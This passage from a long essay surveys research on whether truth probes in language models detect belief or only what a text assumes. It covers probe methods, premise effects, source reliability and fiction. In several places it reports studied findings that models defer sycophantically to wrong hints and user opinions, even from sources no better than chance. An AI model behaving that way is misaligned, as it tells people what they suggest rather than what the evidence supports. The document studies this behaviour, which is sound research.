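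Other defenders exclude many more states by denying that attitudes that actually resist evidence are beliefs. This keeps the regulation strong, but Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti point out that it would also exclude superstitions, prejudices, self-deception and flattering opinions of oneself. Even the bride's certainty about her wedding day might no longer count as a belief. Van Leeuwen's proposal is less drastic if it covers only religious credence, but he then needs a reason to treat faith differently from other convictions that resist evidence.

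The capacity version therefore requires much less of belief than Velleman did. A belief can begin with a story or a wish and survive much contrary evidence, as long as the evidence could weaken or remove it through mechanisms the believer already has. Helton offers this only as a necessary condition, so a state can meet it without being a belief. The condition still excludes some states, which Flores illustrates by contrasting honeybees with certain caterpillars. Honeybees seem to keep a map of their surroundings and change it when another bee's dance indicates where there is pollen. The caterpillars find food by climbing towards the light, and if someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, they climb down and starve.

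## What a test of truth-regulation in a language model must measure

An observer can find out what guides the caterpillars by moving the lamp and watching where they climb. A language model's answers are harder to interpret, because a model can produce false text for reasons unrelated to what it represents as true. Researchers therefore look for a signal of truth in its hidden states. They then have to decide which changes in that signal would indicate belief, since it might also rise when a text merely takes something for granted.

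### How researchers fit a probe

To fit a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They record each statement's hidden state at one layer, usually at the closing full stop, because that position can draw on the whole sentence. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

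The simplest method uses averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The result, θ, points from the middle of the false statements to the middle of the true ones, and it serves as the truth direction. To score a new statement, they centre its hidden state by subtracting the average over the dataset, multiply each number in it by the matching number in θ, and add up the products. The logistic function turns this score, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

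p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2.2 becomes about 0.9.

Logistic regression uses the same function but finds its direction by adjusting it gradually until true statements get high values and false ones get low values. The two methods can find different directions when another feature overlaps with truth. Suppose a model represents how famous a city is along a direction that is not at a right angle to the direction for truth. Logistic regression will tilt its direction to keep fame from causing mistakes. The tilted direction may then separate true statements from false ones well but differ from the direction along which truth varies.

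Marks and Tegmark tested whether this matters by shifting the hidden states of false statements about Spanish vocabulary along each direction. They measured how much this moved LLaMA-2-13B toward labeling the statements true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as for true statements. A difference-of-means direction fitted to statements about cities scored 0.77. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

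Both methods need statements that somebody has already labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method without labels, Contrast-Consistent Search. They write out each yes-or-no question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". From each "Yes" state they subtract the average of all the "Yes" states, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe doesn't simply pick up the last word. They then look for a probe p that makes the following loss as small as possible on average, where x⁺ is the "Yes" version and x⁻ the "No" version:

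[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises low confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The probability of "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction corresponds to truth, so Burns and colleagues try both options and keep the more accurate one. Averaged over five models, their method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers.

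In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, not only truth, can satisfy this loss perfectly. If a question has the property, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version. If it doesn't, the probe does the reverse, so both terms of the loss are always zero. They also took film reviews and randomly added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The method then found a direction for Alice's opinion instead of one for whether the review was positive. This is a serious problem for a test of belief, because the signal could be tracking the view of someone mentioned in the text.

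### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four requirements for treating a representation inside a model as a belief. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy**: the readings are mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence**: the readings roughly obey logic and probability, and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
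- **Uniformity**: the same way of decoding the representation works across different subjects.
- **Use**: the model relies on the representation, in the way appropriate to belief, when it produces text.

Accuracy is closer to the truth norm than to truth-regulation. The bride's belief about her wedding day may be accurate even though it hardly responds to evidence, and a signal in a model could be accurate without responding to anything in the prompt. The signal could also be accurate because it corresponds to what people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't distinguish common belief from truth using simple, uncontroversial statements.

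Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, which would have come closer to truth-regulation. They decided against it because reasonableness is hard to test. Nobody knows which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet. Reasonableness is easier to test within a single prompt, where the experimenter writes the new evidence and can work out roughly how it should change the model's beliefs.

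Coherence doesn't distinguish belief from supposition, because a good argument from a supposition is coherent too. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, probed sentences of the form "Given x, P" to estimate the probability that each of 12 models assigned to a claim P given another claim x. The estimates were close to coherent, with median distances from perfect coherence of 0.015 to 0.062 across three subjects. This suggests that the models' conditional judgements are fairly orderly, but "Given x" prompts a model to suppose x rather than learn it.

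Uniformity matters in practice because researchers can compare a reading after evidence with a reading after a supposition only if the probe measures the same thing in both prompts. Poulis and colleagues found that, in some early layers, a probe fitted to plain statements about cities classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. They also found that asking the model to judge correctness changed the truth direction. The word "suppose" might also change it, so researchers should fit and check the probe on suppositions as well as plain statements.

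High uniformity can even be a sign that a probe is not measuring belief. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes fitted to facts about the world also worked on facts within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. This is useful for a general truth probe, but a signal of belief should distinguish facts about the world from facts within fiction.

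The standard of use is the closest to the motivational view, on which belief is whatever guides action. A test needs this standard because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Marks and Tegmark's shifting experiment is evidence of use, at least when the task is to label statements true or false. But when Ying and colleagues shifted hidden states along the most general direction they found, the model's answers got slightly worse. Suppositions also guide what people go on to say, so a representation could meet this standard without being a belief.

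None of the four standards requires the representation to change in the right way when new evidence arrives. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss change over time separately and leave it open, partly because techniques for measuring it were immature. Truth-regulation is a requirement about such change, and researchers can test it within one conversation. Unlike psychologists, they can give the same subject evidence in one run and a supposition in another without the first affecting the second, because a standard model starts every new conversation in the same state.

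### Learning something and supposing it

Bonanno's *Supposing and learning* contrasts supposing that Q with learning that Q. In learning, a person who didn't previously believe Q receives reliable information that Q is true.

According to standard Bayesian theory, learning and supposing should have the same effect on her confidence in anything else. If she learns Q for certain, and nothing else relevant, her new confidence in H should equal her earlier confidence in H given Q:

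P_new(H) = P_old(H | Q) = P_old(H and Q) / P_old(Q)

The quantity on the right is also how confident she should be in H while supposing Q.

A common kind of experiment can show that a model has connected two statements, but not that it believes either of them. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", then probed a second statement, that the children are wet. The probe's reading on the second statement should rise by the same amount whether the model has learned the first statement or is only supposing it.

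Schouten and colleagues consider two ways a model might handle a premise. It might take the premise as true because the text asserts it, or rely on its own confidence in the premise, whatever the text asserts. They measure departures from both patterns, along with the effects of unrelated and scrambled premises. A person who is only supposing takes every premise as true. A believer falls between the two patterns, because an assertion is some evidence for what it asserts, but how much depends on who made it.

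The size of the effect might distinguish learning from supposing, since the two differ in people. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that used five pairs of American states. For each pair, 20 students learned from a website whether Bill Clinton had won or lost the first state in 1992, then estimated the probability of the same result in the second. Another 20 only supposed the first result, and a third group heard nothing about the first state. The average estimates were 0.64 after learning, 0.53 after supposing and 0.51 in the third group.

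Zhao and colleagues suggest that the students who supposed a result may have failed to imagine how believing it would affect them. If so, a better reasoner wouldn't show the gap between supposing and learning. In two earlier experiments with decks of cards, the average estimates after learning and supposing were almost identical, though participants who learned were more accurate. If a model's estimates changed less when it supposed a result than when it learned one, it might just be bad at supposing. Equal changes might mean that it is good at supposing, so neither result would settle whether the probe detects belief.

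### A bridge that may be closed

The difference is clearer in a person's confidence in Q itself, and in how that confidence changes afterwards. The following example is invented and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

A traveller's confidence that a bridge is closed starts at 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4. A witness who is right 90% of the time reports that it is closed. That report is nine times more likely if the bridge is closed than if it is open. The traveller multiplies the odds by 9 and gets 9 to 4, so her confidence rises to 9/13, or about 0.69.

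If she had instead decided that heads would mean "closed" and tossed a coin, heads would have been equally likely either way. Getting heads would therefore multiply the odds by 1 and leave her confidence at 0.20.

If someone says "Suppose it is closed", she gives closure a probability of 1 throughout the argument. When the argument ends, her confidence is 0.20, as it was before.

The same calculation can be done in logarithms by adding instead of multiplying. The traveller's log-odds start at −1.39, the witness adds log 9, or 2.20, and the total is 0.81. A probe's score z is also a log-odds, so if the probe is well calibrated, the same report should add the same amount to z whatever its starting value. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) points out that a report from a source of reliability q can therefore add at most log(q/(1 − q)). However emphatically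 he speaks, a witness who is right 80% of the time can raise the traveller's confidence only to 0.50.

The bridge example also shows why the wording of the supposition matters. Suppose the traveller divides her confidence as follows:

| | Bridge closed | Bridge open |
|---|---|---|
| River in flood | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| River not in flood | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Her confidence that the river is in flood is 0.20. If she learns for certain that the bridge is closed, it rises to 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. It also rises to 0.75 if she supposes that the bridge *is* closed, because she asks what else is probably true in that case. But if she supposes that the bridge *were* closed, she imagines the world as it is, except for the closure and whatever the closure would change. Closing a bridge doesn't make a river rise, so her confidence in a flood stays at 0.20.

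*Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson 2021) illustrates the difference with Kennedy's assassination. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, because Kennedy was certainly shot. If we suppose instead that Oswald *hadn't* shot him, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

The first kind of supposition follows conditionalization, the rule for learning. The second follows imaging, which moves the probability of each possibility that conflicts with the supposition to the most similar possibility that fits it. In the traveller's case, the 0.75 probability of an open bridge and no flood moves to a closed bridge and no flood.

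An experimenter who compared "The bridge is closed" with "Suppose the bridge were closed" could therefore find a large difference in the readings for a flood, 0.75 against 0.20, and mistake it for the difference between belief and supposition. The difference would come entirely from the supposition being subjunctive, so a fair comparison uses the indicative "Suppose the bridge is closed".

### Predictions for two kinds of signal

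A probe might detect what is assumed in a text rather than what the model believes. Models do seem to represent such assumptions. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes that recover facts about the situation in a text, such as whether a chest is empty or has a key in it. Such a probe can work even if nobody believes the chest exists.

The table below extends the constructed example to compare the two kinds of signal. In most of the passages, travellers plan their route as though the bridge were closed, so the text takes the closure for granted. Their reasons differ from passage to passage. The figures are the readings a probe should give for "The bridge is closed" at the end of each passage.

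| What the passage contains | Belief-like signal | Signal of what the text takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new about the bridge | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A witness who is right 90% of the time reports the closure, and the travellers rely on her | 0.69 | near 1 |
| The travellers toss a coin, get heads, and plan as though the bridge were closed | 0.20 | near 1 |
| An innkeeper pays them to treat the bridge as closed, and they do | 0.20 | near 1 |
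| "Suppose it is closed", while the argument lasts | 1 | near 1 |
| The same supposition, once the argument is over | 0.20 | 0.20, or near 1 if the signal lags behind the text |
| The witness's report, once the travellers have dropped their plans | 0.69 | 0.20, or near 1 if the signal lags behind the text |
| A paragraph about an unrelated bridge | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only some of these passages separate the two signals, because both are about 1 while the supposition lasts. A value of 1 there is not evidence against belief, even though the traveller never comes to believe that the bridge is closed. During the argument, the sentence "The bridge is closed" means that the bridge is closed in the supposed case, and in that case it is true. A signal that stayed at 0.20 throughout, while another signal represented the supposition, would be stronger evidence of belief.

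The witness and the coin contrast most clearly, because the travellers act on both but only the witness gives them evidence. Researchers can test a model with a similar contrast by keeping a report the same and changing only the reliability of its source. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses prompts in which a source's earlier forecasts were accurate either 95% or 55% of the time.

Some models do badly at this, at least in their answers. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), versions of the models Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions after a hint from a source with a stated accuracy r. With four options and wrong hints spread evenly over three of them, a hint should multiply the odds of the option it names by 3r/(1 − r). At chance accuracy, 25%, this factor is 1, so the hint should make no difference. Below 25%, it should count against the option. On average, both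 models moved towards the hinted option even when the stated accuracy was at or below chance. If a probe's signal did the same with the coin toss, it would look more like a signal of what the text puts forward than like belief.

Beliefs and suppositions also differ in persistence. After her plans change, the traveller keeps what she learned from the witness but not what she supposed. A signal of what the text takes for granted should behave the same way in both cases, falling if it updates as the text changes and staying high if it doesn't.

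Even a signal of belief might not return exactly to 0.20 after a supposition ends. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026), models processed texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the withdrawn statement still affected later predictions, multiplying the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" by between about 1.8 and 10 compared with a control text in which a dinner was on Thursday. This resembles the incomplete quarantine of a person who imagines a monster in a closet and then hesitates at the door. Withdrawing a statement differs somewhat from ending a supposition, because a correction is itself evidence, but a similar control would be useful. If a passage about supposing a *different* bridge closed left the reading equally high, the mere mention of a closed bridge would explain it.

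Irrelevant text should not change either signal, so this test mainly checks the probe. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) ran such a check on a probe that separated medical treatments from other things. When the model read clinical trial evidence in which "toaster" appeared as the name of a treatment, the probe consistently classed a toaster as a real treatment after about six mentions. Random sentences from other trials didn't have this effect, so medical language alone was not the cause. The control still doesn't show whether the model had come to treat the claim that a toaster is a treatment as true or was only following the text's use of the word.

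The effect of rewards is harder to test. People can't come to believe something just because someone offers them $1 million, so an offer shouldn't change a signal of belief either. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive a payment, and that nobody knows whether a payment would matter to it. The probe's reading might stay the same only because offers have no effect on the model, so the test is informative only if the same offer changes the model's answers. Rewards can also affect a model earlier, during training. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* shows that a simple reward for following hints can produce a response to sources that carry no information.

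The figures in the table are benchmarks that a model need not match exactly. Velleman and Shah allow that truth regulates human beliefs only loosely, and it would be odd to demand more of a model. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in models' predictions with the changes that Bayes' theorem required, given the models' other predictions. The predictions of every model tested, up to about 15 billion parameters, changed too little. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the log-odds changed at less than half the required rate. At that rate, the witness would raise the reading for the bridge from 0.20 to about 0.41 instead of 0.69. Such a shortfall would matter less than whether the reading was higher after a good witness than after a poor one, and no higher after a coin toss than with no evidence.

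A more sophisticated signal could pass even these tests without indicating belief. It might give the probability that the bridge is closed *according to the text*, calculated from everything the text takes for granted. If the passage describes the witness as right nine times in ten, this signal would also rise to 0.69, and the coin would leave it at 0.20. A model trained to predict text has an obvious use for such a signal, though Herrmann and Levinstein are right that this doesn't prevent the model from also tracking the truth.

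The study by Imran and colleagues illustrates the problem. In one example, the writer of a text prefers "reading social observers", and the researchers measure how much more likely this makes Jane Austen than Shakespeare to be the writer's favourite author. The evidence bears on how the text will continue, not on any real person's taste. A model could handle such evidence well without forming any view about the world.

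To separate this signal from belief, researchers have to use a passage that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Suppose a passage states as a well-known fact that coins in a certain valley land heads only when the bridge is closed, and then states that a coin has just landed heads. The passage implies that the bridge is almost certainly closed. A signal of belief that the bridge is closed should stay close to 0.20, because nearly everything the model has learned about coins is evidence against the passage's claim about them.

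## Whether truth probes follow evidence given in the prompt

Schouten and colleagues tested whether truth probes respond to relevant text and ignore irrelevant text. They used four open models: Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to do what users ask). The probes' readings changed a lot after relevant evidence, but they often changed just as much after nonsense.

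### Real premises and scrambled ones

Most of the results below come from EntailmentBank, a collection of school science questions and the facts that support each answer. In one prompt, the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. Next come a premise, that December is during the winter for New York, and a hypothesis, that one of the two answers is right. The premise supports the hypothesis "December" and contradicts the hypothesis "June". Each sentence ends in "is correct" or "is incorrect", so the researchers can affirm or deny a premise by changing one word. They read the hidden state at the full stop after the hypothesis.

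They compare the reading for a hypothesis on its own, p(H), with the reading after the text affirms the premise, p(H; Q+). The difference is the premise effect:

PE = p(H; Q+) − p(H)

On Llama2-7b, a logistic regression probe trained without premises averaged 0.50 on hypotheses presented alone. After an affirmed premise, it averaged 0.78 on supported hypotheses and 0.24 on contradicted ones. The 0.50 average combines right and wrong answers, so some of the gap between 0.78 and 0.24 may have existed without the premise. Even so, the probe classified 93% of hypotheses correctly when they followed an affirmed premise.

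The researchers also looked for a layer where the probe's reading didn't depend on the premises but still separated true statements from false ones. Such a layer might have held the model's opinion independent of the prompt. They found none in Llama2-7b, which suggests that the model doesn't represent that opinion fully separately from the information in the prompt.

To test irrelevant text, they replaced the letters of the premise with random ones, producing sentences like "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk". They then divided the size of the resulting change by the size of the premise effect:

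error = |p(H; scrambled Q) − p(H)| / |PE|

A score of 0 means that a scrambled premise didn't change the probe's reading, and a score of 1 means that it changed the reading as much as the real premise did. The probe scored 1.04. It scored 0.90 with unrelated premises, though this is less damaging because those premises were facts that had seemed possibly relevant to the question. The same kind of probe did worse on the larger Llama2-13b, scoring 1.80 with scrambled premises and 1.45 with unrelated ones.

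These scores measure how far a reading moves but not in which direction. Real premises moved the readings for right and wrong answers apart, whereas nonsense may have raised readings about as often as it lowered them. An experimenter who averaged over hundreds of prompts could therefore still detect the effect of evidence, but could infer very little from a single reading that rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The problem doesn't seem to lie only in the probe, since the model's own probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect" had almost the same errors, 0.96 and 0.90.

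Training the probe on hypotheses that followed an affirmed premise roughly halved the error for scrambled premises, to 0.52, and reduced the error for unrelated ones to 0.58. The average readings also moved further apart, to 0.92 and 0.10. But training the probe this way makes it harder to interpret. The affirmed premises in its training data always support the right answer, so a direction that tracks what the passage supports would fit that data as well as one that tracks what the model takes to be true.

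### Taking the text's word for it

If a model takes the text's word for a premise, denying the premise should move the hypothesis the opposite way from affirming it. If the model relies on its own view, then "correct" and "incorrect" should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues score departures from each pattern:

face-value error = max{[p(H; Q−) − p(H)] / PE, 0}

own-view error = |p(H; Q−) − p(H; Q+)| / |PE|

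Here p(H; Q−) is the probe's reading for a hypothesis after the text denies the premise. Suppose the reading is 0.5 for the hypothesis alone and 0.8 after the text affirms the premise. If the reading after denial is 0.2, the face-value error is 0 and the own-view error is 2. If it is 0.8, the face-value error is 1 and the own-view error is 0. If it is 0.65, both errors are 0.5.

On EntailmentBank, the logistic regression probe trained without premises had a face-value error of 0.21 and an own-view error of 1.36. When it was trained with premises, the errors were 0.08 and 1.16. Both times, the readings were much closer to what they would be if the model accepted the text as true, even though the text denied plain facts that the model had probably met in training. A person who read, without any explanation, that December is not during New York's winter would hardly change her mind about when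 the days are short. She might accept the premise as the start of a counterfactual story, and Schouten and colleagues point out that a model might do the same. In that case, the probe would be picking up something closer to supposition than to belief.

The pattern is messier for SNLI, a set of statements about pictures that the model can't see. A logistic regression probe trained without premises gave supported hypotheses an average of 0.67 after the text affirmed the premise and 0.75 after it denied the premise. So the statement that the children are wet could get a higher reading when the text denied that the picture showed them playing in water. The wording of SNLI hypotheses often reveals whether they are right, and the researchers think this probe partly learned those clues. When the probe was trained with premises, the averages were in the right order, at 0.93 after an affirmed premise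 and 0.77 after a denied one, but it still fitted neither pattern well.

Instruction tuning made the probe readings in OLMo-7B's later layers depend much more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that the tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, which would suit a program meant to follow its user's lead. They compared only one pair of models, but nearly all chatbots go through this kind of training.

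### Moving a premise inside the model

These results show only that readings for premises and hypotheses are correlated. To test whether one affects the other, the researchers kept the text the same and shifted the hidden states of an affirmed premise towards "false" along the truth direction, in layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b. They then read the hypothesis along the same direction. Readings for supported hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, and readings for contradicted ones rose.

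The rise is the more informative result because if the model had merely copied the altered part of the premise's hidden state to later words, every hypothesis would have moved towards "false". Instead, the effect depended on how the hypothesis was related to the premise, as it would in an inference. The shift is small compared with the effect of adding a premise, so the truth direction probably captures only part of the information the model uses. Directions found by logistic regression had less effect than those computed from averages, as Marks and Tegmark had found when they shifted statements directly.

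Schouten and colleagues conclude that the probes are too incoherent to justify saying that these models believe what the probes mark as true. The intervention does show that the direction affects how a model connects one statement with another, but suppositions have that role as well as beliefs.

### Newer models and longer passages

All four models are old and weak by current standards, and the results in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggest that this matters. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe passed if it ranked a random true statement above a random false one more than half the time, which is a lenient criterion. Still, some of the erratic behaviour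 in Schouten and colleagues' results may come from a model that had no consistent truth direction.

Bao and colleagues then took probes trained only on simple facts and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B as it processed passages of text. They tested whether the probes could distinguish right from wrong answers to reading-comprehension questions, and faithful from unfaithful summaries of news articles. The probes did better than chance on both tasks, and usually improved when the prompt included answer options or worked examples.

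In a related test with general knowledge questions, three of five worked examples had wrong answers, and this made almost no difference to how well the probes judged the final answer. The earlier falsehoods apparently didn't affect the final reading, which is a modest form of quarantine, but an easy one because the earlier answers had no bearing on the final question.

The reading-comprehension results are weaker evidence that the probes follow the passage, because such passages are mostly true and a model could often recognise the right answer from its training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) separates the two possibilities by using prompts that contradict the training. It reports that when a prompt supplied false information, probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified that information as true and the real facts it replaced as false. This result is expected if the probes track what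 the text takes for granted. A believer might respond the same way if the prompt gave her good enough reasons, so the result leaves open how much the quality of those reasons matters.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, also test the effect of irrelevant text, using four newer models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They ask a model to support a statement and then to refute it, and record the hidden state just before each reply begins. They subtract the state for the false reply from the state for the true one to get a "truth vector" for that statement. They then add a passage to the prompt and measure how far the vector turns and whether it gets longer.

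In early layers, the vectors with and without the passage were almost at right angles. They came closer together in the middle layers but never lined up completely. This is a problem for a probe fitted without any passage. If the vector has turned by 60 degrees, for example, the probe's direction captures only half its length, so the probe's reading could fall even though the model separates true from false as sharply as before.

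The researchers compared relevant passages with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to mismatched passages, which belonged to other statements. In the two larger models, relevant passages usually turned the vector further. The effect was greatest when the passage contradicted what a model had presumably learned. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, such passages turned the vector 22 degrees more than random characters did and 13 degrees more than mismatched passages did. In the two smaller models, relevant passages mostly made the vector longer instead of turning it further.

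These results are somewhat better than the older ones, because relevance generally made a measurable difference. But for one set of legal texts, random characters turned the vector in Llama-3.1-8B about 10 degrees more than the relevant passage did. We also can't tell from a vector turning or growing whether the model has come to represent the statement as more likely to be true, so these measurements can't replace the premise effect.

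### Instructions and conclusions that take several steps

A change of wording can look like an effect of evidence. Poulis and colleagues found that, for simple facts about cities, asking the model "Is the following correct?" turned the truth direction by almost 90 degrees, although the question gives no information about the cities. Directions fitted under differently worded instructions were close to one another, so the main difference was between asking for a judgement and not asking. Experiments that add evidence should therefore keep the instruction the same, rather than compare a bare statement with a question about it.

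Harder tasks can cause the opposite problem, where a probe misses a conclusion that the model has reached. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country and tested it on lists of five. It scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on the same task, so the hidden states contained the information, but along a different direction. For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on such sums did little better than chance when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct.

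Real evidence often requires this kind of reasoning. Suppose a prompt reports that four travellers found the bridge closed and two found it open. If the probe's reading for "The bridge is closed" stayed at 0.20, the model might not have used the reports, or the probe might not work on conclusions that require counting. Researchers could check by training a second probe on statements that take the same number of reasoning steps. The models in this study had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may handle longer chains of reasoning more uniformly.

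### Reading what the text says

Another method tries to recover the facts that a passage states, whether or not they are true. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, gave the model Tulu-2-13b descriptions of two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. One set of probes identifies the names, countries, jobs and foods word by word. If the passage mentions Greg, Laura, a nurse and a physicist, the method must then determine which of the two people is the nurse.

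Hidden states for words that belong together share a component, so "Greg" and "nurse" resemble each other in a way that "Greg" and "physicist" don't. To find this component, the researchers first erased the information about who went with what, leaving the model to guess between two countries. They then calculated which small changes to the hidden states of a name and a country, made together, would restore the right answer. This gave a space of 50 dimensions out of 5,120. Swapping two people's components within that space made the model swap their countries in its answers, so the model uses this information.

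The probes learned from simple template sentences but also worked on short stories. The researchers scored them by dividing the number of facts in both the probe's list and the true list by the number in at least one of them. The probes averaged 0.99 on templates and 0.90 on stories, while asking the model directly averaged 1.00 and 0.98. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the passage, the scores for the model's answers fell to 0.49 and 0.48, while the probes' scores stayed at 0.99 and 0.90.

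An instruction can change a model's answers without changing its internal record of the passage, which is a strong reason to examine both. Feng and colleagues describe that record as the model's beliefs about the passage. But their probes assign no degree of confidence to what they extract, and the passages contain no evidence that Greg is a nurse beyond the statement itself. The record could be just as accurate for a story that the model represented as fiction. It resembles the signal of what is assumed in a text much more than a belief about the world.

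### Good sources and poor ones

None of these experiments varies how trustworthy the evidence is, which is the difference between the reliable witness and the coin toss. Many other experiments have varied it, but they measured the effect on models' answers rather than on truth probes. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four recent models had answered correctly and asked them again with a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. They attributed the suggestion to a source with a stated accuracy on earlier questions. The higher the stated accuracy, the more often the models switched to the source's answer.

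Other models are less consistent. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) raised a source's stated reliability from 20% to 90%, which increased how often a Gemma model followed the source's wrong answer from 1.3% to 58.6%. The rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model, and only from 7.4% to 9.6% for GPT-5.4. A model that is already sure of the right answer should resist even a good source, so a low rate isn't necessarily a failure to respond to evidence.

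Ignoring a source's reliability is harder to excuse when the model can tell which source is better. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found that swapping the track records of two sources changed Qwen3.5-27B's final choices by only about 0.7 percentage points. The effect was no larger when the model had correctly identified the more reliable source. Repetition can also have too much influence, since repeating a claim adds little reason to think it true. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models preferred facts from institutions to facts from individuals and social media, but the preference reversed when a less credible source's claim appeared several times.

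Shapira and colleagues also found a very small set of weights in open models that supported deference to a user's mistaken opinion. When they set those weights to zero, the models deferred less but also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The same weights therefore seem to be involved in changing an answer for both good and bad reasons. The experiment doesn't show whether a truth direction responds to a source's reliability, because it only identifies weights that affect answers.

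Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer the most exact account of gradual change. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers that fitted a certain personality, such as a psychopath's, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. They treat this probability as the model's belief in a hidden concept c, as opposed to its absence c′, and apply the arithmetic from the bridge example to the examples x:

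log[p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log[p(c) / p(c′)] + log[p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The last term grows with the number of examples, N, but more slowly than N itself. In their model it is proportional to N^(1−α), where α measures how sharply the effect of later examples declines. If α were 0.5, 16 examples would count four times as much as one, and 64 eight times as much. As N grows, the probability stays low at first, then climbs quickly and levels off.

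The researchers also added a steering vector to the hidden states, computing it as a difference between averages, much as Marks and Tegmark compute a truth direction. In their account, steering changes the first term on the right, the prior odds, while the examples change the second, so the two effects add up. Their predictions for held-out cases had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

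That is impressive evidence of orderly updating, but the hidden concept is a personality that the model should continue, not a fact about the world. More examples give the model better reason to expect another answer of the same kind, whether or not anything in those answers is true. Bigelow and colleagues measure the probabilities of answers, as do the studies of source reliability. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that research on sources has mostly measured chosen answers, accuracy or a single probability. A search found no experiments that vary a source's reliability, or the strength of evidence, and measure the result with a truth probe.

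*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) already provides suitable prompts. They describe a fictional village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast the river's behavior each week. According to a log in the prompt, one was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The study asks models to rate claims that each man endorses, from 0 to 100, and swaps the names so that neither has an advantage. If the claim were about next week's river, the better forecaster's endorsement should multiply its odds by nine, like the witness's report about the bridge, and the other man's should leave them unchanged, like the coin. Comparing a probe's readings for the same claim when each man endorses it would show whether the truth direction follows the evidence or only the assertion.

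## Whether truth probes keep fiction and role-play apart from fact

A novel's description of a war isn't evidence that the war took place, and an actor playing Aristotle can insist that the Sun goes round the Earth without believing it. So if a truth probe detects something like belief in a language model, its reading for a claim should hardly change because a story contains the claim or a character believes it. In experiments from 2026, the readings mostly stayed the same when the prompt made it clear that a story was fiction. The results for role-play vary much more.

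### Facts about stories

Ying and colleagues found that their probes worked on both real and fictional facts. They paired claims they count as true, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", with false ones, such as the claim that Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. In each prompt, a user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with the claim. The researchers read the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B over the reply and trained separate probes on fiction, empirical facts, definitions, logic and ethics. The probes for definitions, logic and ethics also worked on fiction.

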